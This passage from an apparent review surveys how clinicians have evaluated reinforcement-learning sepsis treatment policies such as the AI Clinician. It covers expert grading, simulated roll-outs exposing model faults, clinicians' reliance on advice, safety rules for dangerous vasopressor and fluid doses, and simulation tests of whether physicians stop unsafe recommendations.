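The experts often disagreed even when rating treatment for a single four-hour block. Their ratings differed by more than three points for 28 of the 88 treatments, and they had to agree on a score through discussion. The researchers had picked complex cases, so agreement may be better in ordinary ones. A panel could not rate every possible course of treatment for a whole day, because choosing among the AI Clinician's 25 actions in each of six blocks gives about 244 million sequences.

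Another recent study had clinicians grade entire courses of treatment after they had ended. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians 150 discharge summaries of patients with sepsis and asked them to score each hospital stay from 1 to 5. The clinicians agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.917, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance.

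This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the scale reserves 1 and 2 for patients who died and 3 to 5 for those who survived, and a discharge summary normally reveals which happened. The scale comes closest to judging treatment where it separates rapid deaths that doctors might have prevented from prolonged, largely inevitable ones. A patient can also recover well despite poor doses. Tan and colleagues trained a new policy using scores of this kind, which a language model assigned to thousands of stays, but the clinicians did not grade the sequences the policy recommended.

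### Roll-outs beside the medical record

To grade a sequence of doses that no patient received, a clinician needs some account of how the patient would have responded. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used the model to simulate that response. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its developers' public code, using 20,090 admissions from the same Boston database. The transition table generated each next state, as in the developers' simulations, but here the learned policy chose the doses. Each simulated trajectory, or roll-out, ended in 90-day survival or death, or after 20 blocks. Because the transitions are random, the researchers generated five roll-outs for each patient they examined. They plotted the simulated vital signs and doses beside the real ones and read the clinical notes from the whole stay.

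This makes the clinician's task easier, because the computer has already predicted how the patient will fare and the clinician only has to judge whether the prediction is believable.

Nobody can read thousands of charts this way, so Ji and colleagues searched for patients whose roll-outs were likely to reveal faults. To find surprisingly aggressive treatment, they listed the 15 states in which doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1 per cent of the time. From the ten states where that action was rarest, they picked one in which the policy called for far more fluid and vasopressor than doctors usually gave. To find surprisingly good outcomes, they compared the average reward of the roll-outs with the reward for real patients who started in the same state. Among the states with large gaps, they picked one in which the real patient had died within 90 days but every roll-out ended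 in survival.

The search for aggressive treatment turned up the case of a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Her doctors started fluids and vasopressors about eight hours after she entered intensive care. Radiology notes from around hour 12 described signs of fluid on the lungs. By hour 20 the doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments. She came off sedation and the breathing tube within the first day, received diuretics to remove excess fluid, and went home five days after the operation.

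At hour 20 her state was close to normal apart from a mildly raised white cell count. Doctors treating patients in this state most often gave 30 mL of fluid, roughly enough to keep an intravenous line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. Ji and colleagues saw no clear reason to support her blood pressure, and thought the extra fluid would probably have raised the risk of more fluid on the lungs. A clinician can reject this recommendation without estimating her chance of surviving 90 days.

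Her roll-outs were odd in other ways. Two of the five ended within four hours of the restarted treatment, as if she had left intensive care, and in most of the five she left while still on a vasopressor. Her blood pressure barely changed in the block after the drug began, although her real pressure had risen promptly after an earlier dose. In one roll-out the dose reached 0.675 µg/kg/min at hours 32–36, but the pressure did not rise until hours 40–44. The plotted values are medians for groups of similar patients, which may smooth out some of the response, but a delay of several hours after such a large dose does not fit how the drug works.

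The search for good outcomes identified the case of a man who had collapsed. His doctors found a lot of fluid around his right lung and a mass that proved to be stage IIIA lung cancer. They drained the fluid, gave antibiotics and vasopressors, and began reducing the vasopressors at hour 44. Twelve days after the end of the trajectory, he, his family and the doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. In all five roll-outs, however, he survived at least 90 days with little fluid or vasopressor. Two roll-outs ended after four hours and another after 12, whereas the average intensive care stay is 3.3 days.

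His case is stronger evidence against the model's prediction than against the doses. Limited treatment may have been reasonable for him, but neither fluid nor a vasopressor could treat his tumour, and the model had too little information about it.

These two patients, like the single chart in the 2019 critique, cannot discredit a whole policy, especially since the researchers chose them for being surprising. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such anecdotes do not prove that anything is fundamentally wrong with the model. They investigated each oddity in the full data.

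### Six survivors out of six

They first had to explain why the policy preferred doses that doctors rarely gave. The training records contained the surgical patient's state 632 times. Doctors chose the common action 161 times, and 148 of those patients (92 per cent) survived. They chose the recommended action six times, and all six survived. On the AI Clinician's scale from minus 100 to plus 100, these outcomes average about 84 for the common action and 100 for the recommended one.

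Six patients are far too few to support that preference. The lower end of an exact 95 per cent confidence interval is the survival rate $p$ at which six survivors out of six would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

$$p^6=0.025,\qquad p=0.025^{1/6}\approx 0.54$$

The interval for the rare action runs from about 54 to 100 per cent, which contains the whole interval for the common action, about 87 to 96 per cent. If the rare doses were no better than the usual ones, all six patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time, since 0.92 to the power of six is about 0.6.

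Policy iteration does not account for this uncertainty. It picks the action with the highest estimated value, and estimates based on only a few patients are the most likely to be very high by chance. The rare action occurred six times, so it also passed the developers' threshold of five. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system does not suggest decisions that doctors "nearly never" took, but this threshold alone cannot guarantee that in a state that appears hundreds of times.

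The surgical patient's state was not an isolated case. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which the recommended action was rarest. Doctors had taken that action an average of 6.4 times per state (1.5 per cent of the time), compared with 154.5 times (35.7 per cent) for the most common action. These states accounted for 26.2 per cent of all transitions in the training data. In 99 of the 100, the most common treatment included no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of all non-zero doses.

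These figures come from a reconstruction that used a somewhat different group of patients but, unlike the model in the 2019 critique, followed the developers' own code. They give part of the breakdown that neither side published in that exchange. In many states, the policy recommended vasopressors where doctors usually gave none. The count does not show how many patients in those states had low blood pressure.

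### Discharged while still on a vasopressor

Doctors normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch them for a while before discharging them from intensive care. Ji and colleagues counted how often trajectories broke this pattern, both in the training records and in the roll-outs. A large dose again means one in the upper half of non-zero doses.

| Trajectories of patients who survived 90 days | Ended on any vasopressor | Ended on a large dose |
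|---|---|---|
| Real stays that ended in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Real stays that outlasted the time limit | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Roll-outs that ended in discharge | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Some of the real cases may be artefacts, because the data use the highest vasopressor dose in each block, so a patient who received the drug briefly and then stabilised would still count as being on it. The policy also favours vasopressors more than doctors do, which by itself would make roll-outs end on them more often. Neither explanation makes it plausible that half of surviving patients would leave intensive care on these drugs.

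Part of the trouble came from how the code handled long stays. When a stay exceeded the 20-block limit, the code added a final step straight to the 90-day outcome. A patient who was still critically ill on a high dose could therefore appear to go from intensive treatment to survival in one step. Because the transition table does not record how much time has passed, these sudden endings can occur at any point in a roll-out, even within hours of its start, instead of only at the twentieth block.

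The developers had missed this in their own check. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated the clinician policy, the average length was 14.51 blocks, almost the same as the 14.42 in the data. Ji and colleagues ran a similar simulation and compared the full range of lengths. The real lengths formed a rough bell shape, while the simulated ones included many more short stays, with steadily fewer stays at longer lengths. Because this simulation used the doctors' usual doses, the fault must be in the table, not the learned policy. But the learned policy was the best one for that table, so the error can affect its recommendations. If the table lets a patient go straight from a high dose to survival, the policy can earn its reward without ever weaning the patient off the drug.

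A clinician who spots such a jump has found a real fault, whatever the policy would do for actual patients. Finding no fault would prove much less. Even if the researchers repaired the early endings and every roll-out then looked plausible, the policy could still raise mortality by two or three percentage points without any reader of individual charts noticing. The 1,000 patients in ARISE FLUIDS were too few to settle a difference of that size, so reading a few dozen imagined courses cannot settle it either.

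### A policy short enough to read

Trajectory inspection follows a few paths through a policy with 750 states. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead built a policy small enough to read in full. They used 15,653 stays from the same Boston database, all of patients with low blood pressure, with or without sepsis, and divided them into one-hour intervals. Within the hours when MAP was below 65, they looked for moments when doctors had treated similar patients differently, and grouped these moments into 19 "decision regions".

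In each region the policy chooses among four actions: no treatment, fluids only, vasopressors only, or both. Everywhere else it leaves the decision to usual practice. The researchers trained one version to raise blood pressure, one to lower the estimated risk of death, and one to improve survival at 30 days. One figure shows all three beside what doctors did. Other charts show the average measurements in each region and where patients tended to move after each action.

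A clinician who can see the whole policy does not depend on someone else's choice of surprising cases. Zhang and colleagues thought much of the policy looked sensible. All three versions were less likely to recommend treatment in regions with higher blood pressure. In region 2, where blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements were reassuring, two versions recommended no treatment, although doctors tended to give vasopressors. The researchers thought this more conservative approach might be reasonable.

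The recommendations for regions 6 and 7 looked suspicious. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressor and needed high levels of oxygen, so doctors might hesitate to give more fluid, which could enter the lungs. Patients in region 7 had already received high vasopressor doses. The policy tended to recommend both fluid and vasopressor in both regions, as if the earlier doses mattered less than clinicians believe.

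In regions 17 and 18, which contained the most severe cases of low blood pressure, two of the three versions recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, and that the algorithm therefore found little benefit in treating them. This explanation is less convincing for one of the two versions, which aimed to raise blood pressure. Vasopressors can raise blood pressure even in a patient who later dies, so a recommendation to withhold them suggests a problem in the data or the model.

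The table is readable partly because it leaves out the doses. If a patient received fluids and later a vasopressor during one visit to a region, the record for that visit became "both". An entry for fluids could stand for 100 mL or for the 5.1 litres in the running total, so a clinician could approve every row and still miss the overdose. Roll-outs include the doses but show only a few patients, so a thorough inspection would need the table as well as the roll-outs.

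Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their policies are correct. They read the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the recommendations, to find out why. The notes contained general plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for specific actions. Other clinicians could suggest explanations for each disagreement, but they could not tell from the notes whether the policy or the doctor was wrong.

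## What it shows when a clinician accepts or rejects a recommendation

Researchers can also show a recommendation to a doctor who is about to choose a dose and see whether the doctor takes it. Doctors accept or refuse advice for many reasons, some unrelated to whether the dose is good, so this isn't a direct test of the policy, even though the doctor knows both treatments and has the patient's measurements.

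Suppose the doctor treating the hypothetical 58-year-old plans to give 400 mL of fluid in hours 4–8, and the computer recommends 100 mL. If she then gives 250 mL, she has partly followed the recommendation without agreeing with it. A colleague who had already planned to give 100 mL agrees with the recommendation but has not followed it. Another doctor might still give 400 mL but find the recommendation useful because it prompted him to listen to the patient's lungs again. Whether 100 mL is right is a separate question, which depends on how this patient would fare after that dose compared with the other possible doses.

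### Grading without an answer key

In diagnosis, researchers can check advice against a known answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares physicians' answers to medical questions with and without help from a language model. Physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted the model's answer 64 per cent of the time when it was right, and those who had been right kept their own answer 65 per cent of the time when the model was wrong. Nobody can calculate such figures for fluid doses, because nobody can tell which recommendations are right.

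In their 2023 study of 24 intensive care clinicians, Sivaraman and colleagues compared each decision with three stand-ins for the right answer: the computer's recommendation, the treatment the real patient had received, and the choice made by a majority of senior physicians who saw the case without advice. These standards could conflict. For a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure, the computer recommended more fluid and no change in vasopressors, and most of the senior physicians chose the same. Her own doctor had instead left the fluids unchanged and increased the vasopressor.

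One participant proposed validating the system by checking that it matched their own decisions 95 per cent of the time. By that standard, a policy that copies the doctor gets a perfect score, and any improvement on the doctor's practice counts as an error.

### How far a recommendation moves the dose

To find out whether doctors follow advice, researchers need to know what the doctors would have done without it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' prescriptions with and without advice from the AI Clinician. Three of the system's developers co-wrote the paper. Each of the 86 intensive care doctors in the study completed 16 trials, the first four for practice, in which they prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. The cases came from a set of 24 patients.

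Each doctor worked under four conditions. In one, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In the other three, the doctor also saw either the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much doses given with advice differed from those given without it.

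| Added information | Average shift in fluid | Average shift in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL/h (p = 0.872) | 0.04 µg/kg/min (p = 0.201) |
| AI Clinician's dose | 90 mL/h (p = 0.002) | 0.05 µg/kg/min (p = 0.010) |
| AI Clinician's dose with explanation | 85 mL/h (p = 0.007) | 0.05 µg/kg/min (p = 0.002) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the added information had no effect. A shift of 90 mL an hour is considerable because it would add up to 360 mL over four hours, nearly as much as the hypothetical patient received in her second interval.

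The researchers ignored the direction of each shift, so 50 mL more and 50 mL less both counted as 50. Ordinary differences between doctors also produce such shifts, which may be why 70 mL an hour could still be a chance result. The table therefore shows that doctors prescribed differently when they saw the computer's dose, but it doesn't show how close they came to it. It is also weak evidence that doctors trust a computer more than their colleagues, because the other doctors' doses differed from the computer's, and the doctors saw them as a spread of values instead of a single number.

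Prescriptions varied less between doctors when the recommended doses were lower than those doctors gave without advice, and more when the recommended doses were higher. This may be because doses cannot fall below zero, so doctors who lower their doses end up near one another, while a high recommendation separates those who follow it from those who don't. Close agreement among doctors who have all seen a low recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the low dose is right.

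The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of her group, one of the AI Clinician's 750 states. This might help a doctor judge whether the system had grouped her correctly, but it doesn't explain why the dose suits that group. Doctors in training rated the explanations at 2.22 out of 5 for usefulness, and senior doctors at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's doses matched the explained recommendations. Doctors in training rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors at 2.16. Doctors with a low opinion of the system had still changed their doses after seeing its advice, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected its influence.

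### Ignoring, negotiating, considering, relying

In the 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues had clinicians think aloud, which revealed some of the reasons for their choices. Each clinician treated one patient without advice and then three with recommendations from a retrained AI Clinician. The first recommendation was plain text. The second came with a chart of the measurements that had determined the patient's group, and the third came with a ranking of five possible treatments.

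Clinicians chose the same treatment as the computer about 42 per cent of the time (about ten decisions in 24), whichever version they saw, and 33 per cent of the time (eight in 24) when they did not see the recommendation. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without it. The measure was also coarse, because clinicians could only start or increase each treatment, stop or decrease it, or leave it alone. A clinician who wanted to give a litre of fluid would count as agreeing with a recommendation of 75 mL.

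Clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed the chart instead of plain text, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. The chart did not make them agree with the system more often. Some of the gain in confidence may have come from practice, since everyone saw the plain text first.

From the recordings, the researchers identified four ways of handling the advice.

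| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Decided every case on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts of the advice and rejected, changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Adopted the whole recommendation in some cases and dismissed it in others |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

Some acceptances are weak evidence that the recommendation was good. One clinician would have tried fluid first but was comfortable with the vasopressor the computer recommended, adding, "I think it's a coin toss anyway." Another was ambivalent about a patient and let the computer decide. Neither clinician had a strong preference, and both might have accepted the opposite recommendation just as easily.

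Rejections are more informative when the clinician gives a reason. One participant objected that a patient did not have low blood pressure and asked why the computer recommended starting vasopressors. A colleague could check this objection against the patient's chart. Another participant refused a recommendation because "we never jump straight to vasopressors". This objection applies a rule from the clinician's training, and the EVIS trial is now testing that rule.

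Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. In a real unit, the result could justify rejecting a recommendation that was reasonable given the data in the computer. A count of rejections alone would not distinguish this case from the rejection of a dangerous dose.

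### A treatment nobody has tested

The clinicians who negotiated often produced a treatment of their own. One, advised to start a vasopressor, preferred to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. With advice, the clinicians' choices were less like those of senior physicians who had decided without it, but only six of the 36 decisions that differed from the senior physicians' usual choice fully matched the policy's recommendation. With so few decisions, this pattern could be due to chance, but it suggests that the advice moved some clinicians away from usual practice without getting them to follow the policy fully.

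Neither standard estimate covers such a mixture. The learned policy's value is estimated as if every dose followed its recommendations, while the clinician policy's value is estimated from doctors who had no computer advice. A doctor who accepts the recommendation for less fluid but declines the vasopressor recommended with it is following neither policy. The result may be worse than under either one, because the policy paired the smaller volume with a drug to support blood pressure.

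A clinical trial could measure how patients fare when doctors are free to adapt the policy's advice. Hospitals would want to know this, but the result would depend on the doctors' decisions as well as the policy. Doctors could make a good policy appear useless by ignoring it, or a poor one appear harmless by correcting it.

Sivaraman and colleagues observed such corrections in their October 2026 experiment with 228 critical care physicians. The advice came from a simpler system than the AI Clinician. For each patient, it looked up 100 similar cases and recommended the treatment followed by the fewest in-hospital deaths. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. A decision counted as optimal if the expert panel had given the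 chosen treatment its highest score for that case.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose far better treatments than the one recommended. They chose exactly what the computer recommended in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent among physicians without advice. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice, so the acceptance rate did not reflect the quality of the advice. But when the advice was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by keeping the recommended fluids and changing the vasopressor. These neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments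 further from the recommendation.

Counting only full acceptances would have missed these adjustments. The experiment still does not show that advice improves care. None of the three kinds of advice produced significantly better decisions than no advice, and the only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. The scores are also expert opinions about written cases, and no patient received any of the adapted treatments.

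### Which information changed the doctors' reasoning

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, from April 2026, breaks computer advice into eight kinds of information: a patient's typical features, unusual features, a risk score, the difference in risk between treatments, how often colleagues chose a treatment, whether most of them chose the same one, the mention of a treatment, and an outright recommendation. The researchers followed six care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud over four complicated sepsis cases, three with some of this information and one without.

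Mentioning a treatment could be enough to change a decision. One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving them and 9 did. Only one of the six physicians without computer information considered them.

Highlighting a patient's unusual features had a different effect. For a woman in her sixties, the computer highlighted a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluid. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked further, found that a recent heart scan showed no current valve disease, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who worked without the computer gave her more than a litre. The system would have advised against fluid, so the information led the four physicians away from its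 recommendation. A list of the patient's typical features, similar to the explanation in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, had no visible influence.

Seeing colleagues' choices made some physicians doubt their own plans. One wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, which remove fluid, but noticed that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to deal with the excess. For a woman in her eighties, many physicians hesitated between fluid and a vasopressor. Those who saw that most colleagues had not used a vasopressor all chose fluid, but the doctor who treated her had given diuretics. Common practice helped these physicians choose between two options, but neither was necessarily the best one.

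This seems to conflict with the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which seeing other doctors' doses had no significant effect. The difference may be because Nagendran and colleagues showed a spread of doses, whereas the 2026 screens could show that most doctors had chosen one treatment or that hardly anyone had chosen another. The 2026 observations also come from only a few physicians per case.

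Physicians least wanted advice when they thought a case was straightforward. They said guidelines and hospital rules largely settled the first steps of treatment, such as giving fluids and vasopressors for low blood pressure. For these steps, they wanted the computer to confirm the rule. New information took time to read, and if it conflicted with the guideline, they trusted the guideline more. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much more fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. Five clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* made a similar distinction.

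The researchers chose all four cases for their complexity, but many physicians considered some of them routine. Physicians' resistance to a recommendation therefore depended on how they saw the case. A physician who thinks the guideline already determines the treatment may reject a recommendation without considering whether it suits the patient.

### Grades given after seeing the computer's dose

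These effects make it difficult to use advised doctors as judges of the advice. Researchers can express the influence as a weight, the share of the distance between a person's own estimate and the recommended one that the person moves:

$$w=\frac{\text{final}-\text{own}}{\text{recommended}-\text{own}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The doctor who moved from 400 to 250 mL when the computer recommended 100 gave the advice a weight of 0.5.

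In the pathology experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made estimates alone and again with a computer's advice. They moved towards the computer's estimate whether this made their own better or worse, on average closing about half the gap (a weight of 0.51). Sepsis doctors may respond differently, but a weight of this size would seriously distort a comparison of doses. If a doctor's dose and the computer's were 300 mL apart before the advice, they would be about 150 mL apart afterwards, and the computer would appear twice as close to expert judgement although its recommendation had not changed.

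The same problem arises when researchers show a panel of doctors the computer's dose and ask whether it is acceptable, because seeing the dose partly shapes their judgment. Averaging over more doctors does not remove this influence, because they have all seen the same dose. Their answers can still be valuable, especially when a doctor points out a specific danger, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among doctors who had not seen the dose.

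### Recording the doctor's own dose first

An obvious remedy is to have doctors write down a dose before they see the computer's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the computer's findings from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional judgement.

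When the computer flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who judged first. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who judged first were less accurate than the other group when the computer was right (94 per cent against 96) but more accurate when it was wrong (66 per cent against 62).

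The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the computer's advice, about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with it. They called the advice helpful for 17 per cent of the images, against 36 per cent in the other group, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished assessment takes effort. That effort matters if the advice is meant to help the doctor, but not if a researcher only wants an independent grade, because the doctor gives that grade before the advice appears.

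Other evidence suggests that advice can still help clinicians who have already made a judgement. In the randomised trial of diagnosis reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the computer's opinion before forming their own, 82 per cent when they saw it afterwards, and 75 per cent without it. The difference between the first two scores was not significant. In the sepsis simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians recorded their doses before seeing the computer's, which were sometimes deliberately unsafe. They still changed their prescriptions in 46 per cent of trials.

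Comparing the doctor's first dose with the recommendation shows whether the doctor already agreed with the computer, and comparing it with the final dose shows how much the advice changed the doctor's decision. But a dose chosen before seeing the recommendation can still be wrong. In the same simulation study, physicians' first doses varied widely even though everyone had the same information, so a recommendation could match one doctor's dose and be far from another's.

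Having a separate panel score the treatments can reduce the dependence on any one doctor's judgment. In the October 2026 experiment, five experts scored every available treatment before the physicians took part and without seeing the computer's output. The researchers could therefore tell whether a physician's choice scored higher or lower than the recommendation, but not whether the advice had changed the physician's mind, because nobody recorded a decision before seeing it. Scoring the treatments this way prevents the computer from influencing the scores, but beliefs the experts share can still bias them. If all five had learned never to start a vasopressor before giving fluid, they could independently give low scores to an early vasopressor that would have helped the patient.

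## Whether clinicians can recognise an unsafe recommendation

Even when experts are uncertain which dose is best, they can agree that some doses are dangerous. A dose is safe here if it avoids serious harm that a competent doctor could foresee, even if another dose would be better for the patient.

A policy can meet this standard and still cause deaths by recommending doses that are each only slightly worse than the doctor's. Passing a safety test may make a policy fit for a clinical trial, but it is not evidence that the policy saves lives.

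### Four rules for dangerous doses

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined which doses would count as unsafe for the AI Clinician. The team included safety engineers from the University of York and three of the system's developers. With the help of expert clinicians, they wrote four rules, covering too much and too little of each treatment, and counted how often doctors in the Boston records had broken them. Two of the rules use central venous pressure, which is measured in a large vein near the heart and roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

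| Decision that breaks the rule | When the rule applies | Times it applied | Share broken by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and at most 20 mL/h of fluid | MAP below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B: vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: no fluid | MAP of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 53.8% |
| D: more than 240 mL/h of fluid | MAP of 75 or more, over 10 litres already accumulated, central venous pressure of 15 or more | 9,409 | 37.4% |

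Festor and colleagues call such decisions "obviously" dangerous, yet doctors broke the two rules about untreated low blood pressure more often than they kept them. Either doctors very often make a serious error or the rules leave out something the doctors knew. The researchers trained another model to predict when a doctor would break each rule. Doctors were more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation, so they may have tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well. The breaches of rule D look more like mistakes, because they were more common when patients were passing little urine. Giving such patients a lot of fluid is a common habit that may do harm without helping the kidneys.

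Doctors probably broke some of the rules deliberately. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had decided to limit treatment, but expect that some dying patients remained in the data. They also mention patients with a brain haemorrhage, whose doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure to abnormally high levels. They acknowledge that nobody has established exact thresholds for low or high pressure, so they repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs. The AI Clinician broke rules A, B and D less often than doctors did, and the difference for rule C was not significant.

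Doctors broke at least one rule in about 2.2 per cent of the decisions in the data, and the AI Clinician did so 6 per cent less often. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each breach, compared with a reward of 100 for survival. The retrained version recommended low doses of vasopressor more often and broke the rules 12 per cent less often than doctors did.

These improvements are modest. According to the published totals, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe recommendations. Even if it had broken rules B and D as often as doctors did, and rule C every time, those three rules would account for only 7,164 of them. The other 12,915 must be breaches of rule A. So in at least 44 per cent of the moments when a patient's MAP was below 55, the system recommended no vasopressor and almost no fluid. The same calculation gives at least 40 per cent for the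 retrained version. A penalty only discourages a decision, so the policy will still choose it wherever the estimated benefit is large enough.

In 2019 the developers dismissed the critics' chart of an untreated patient because it came from a different model. But their own model often recommends almost no treatment at even lower blood pressures. Some of these recommendations may be as defensible as the doctors' decisions to wait. The count of these recommendations also covers separate moments, so it can't show whether the system would have left anyone untreated for ten hours.

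### Sudden changes of vasopressor dose

A dose of norepinephrine that is acceptable for a patient who has been on it all morning may be dangerous for one who was on none an hour ago. The drug wears off within minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse. A sudden increase can drive blood pressure too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors therefore change the dose gradually, and Habli and Lawton had warned that the AI Clinician might recommend abrupt changes.

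With two colleagues at York, they tested the warning on a neural-network policy similar to the AI Clinician in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020). They counted how many of 2,160 patients would see the largest possible jump in dose from one interval to the next, between no vasopressor and the top dose level (typically 0.786 µg/kg/min). Doses above 0.5 already count as high. They then built a modified policy that received the latest change in dose as an extra input and was penalised for recommending such a jump.

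| Policy | Patients with the largest jump | Time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician policy | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 7.9% | 24% | 8.07 |

The modification removed more than three quarters of the jumps, but also about three quarters of the learned policy's estimated advantage over doctors. If the estimates are right, avoiding abrupt changes means losing most of that advantage. But the estimates may be wrong, and much of the original advantage may have depended on doses that no doctor would give and few patients had received. Jia and colleagues still prefer the modified policy because it is closer to what clinicians know to be safe.

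The 35 per cent figure describes the recommendations a doctor would have seen on the screen, which differ somewhat from the doses patients would have received if the policy had guided their treatment. The researchers asked the policy for a dose at each point in the stays of real patients, who were being treated by their own doctors. Under the policy's doses, the patients' condition would have developed differently, and the policy might have made more or fewer jumps. Not every jump is an error, either. Doctors made the same jump in 57 of the patients, some of whom had presumably just collapsed.

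### Thirty-eight physicians and an invented adviser

Written rules cover only the hazards that someone has thought of. For other hazards, a hospital would have to rely on the bedside doctor to refuse a dangerous dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a test of whether doctors would refuse, held in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Each of 38 intensive care physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a paper chart, a vital signs monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. After prescribing doses for the next hour, the physician saw the computer's recommendation, which was safe for four of the patients and unsafe for two. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

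The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. This is a better question about safety than whether the physician agrees, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. The earlier experiment with 86 doctors measured only how much advice changed their prescriptions.

In the 228 trials, physicians stopped 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the 152 safe ones, a difference far too large to be chance. About 13 unsafe recommendations would still have gone ahead. If asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as catching an unsafe recommendation, physicians caught 92 per cent and about six would have gone ahead.

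The study's abstract compares this 92 per cent with the 29 per cent for safe advice, but the comparison is unfair because only the first figure includes requests for help. Physicians also asked for a senior opinion after 36 per cent of the safe recommendations, so by the same count they stopped or referred between 36 and 65 per cent of them. A senior colleague would presumably have approved many of these, but that takes time, and a busy unit may have nobody free at night.

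Physicians with under five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the others, but the two groups stopped unsafe advice at similar rates. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their answer. The two who changed theirs were both junior, and both had first decided to stop the unsafe dose.

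### Wide disagreement about doses, less about danger

The physicians' first doses, chosen before they saw any advice, allow a direct comparison of the two standards. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among the 19 physicians whose eye movements the researchers could record, fluid prescriptions differed from the group's mean for the same patient by an average of 217 mL/h. Over four hours this comes to nearly 870 mL, more than twice what the hypothetical patient received in her second interval. Vasopressor doses differed from the mean by an average of 0.04 µg/kg/min. Physicians also gave less fluid to a patient who had already received more, and were cautious with both treatments for the patient with leaking heart valves.

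Physicians who differed this much about the right dose still stopped most of the same recommendations. Those whose own doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to let an unsafe recommendation through, although there were so few misses that a real link could easily have gone undetected. This is the best support so far for treating safety as a separate standard.

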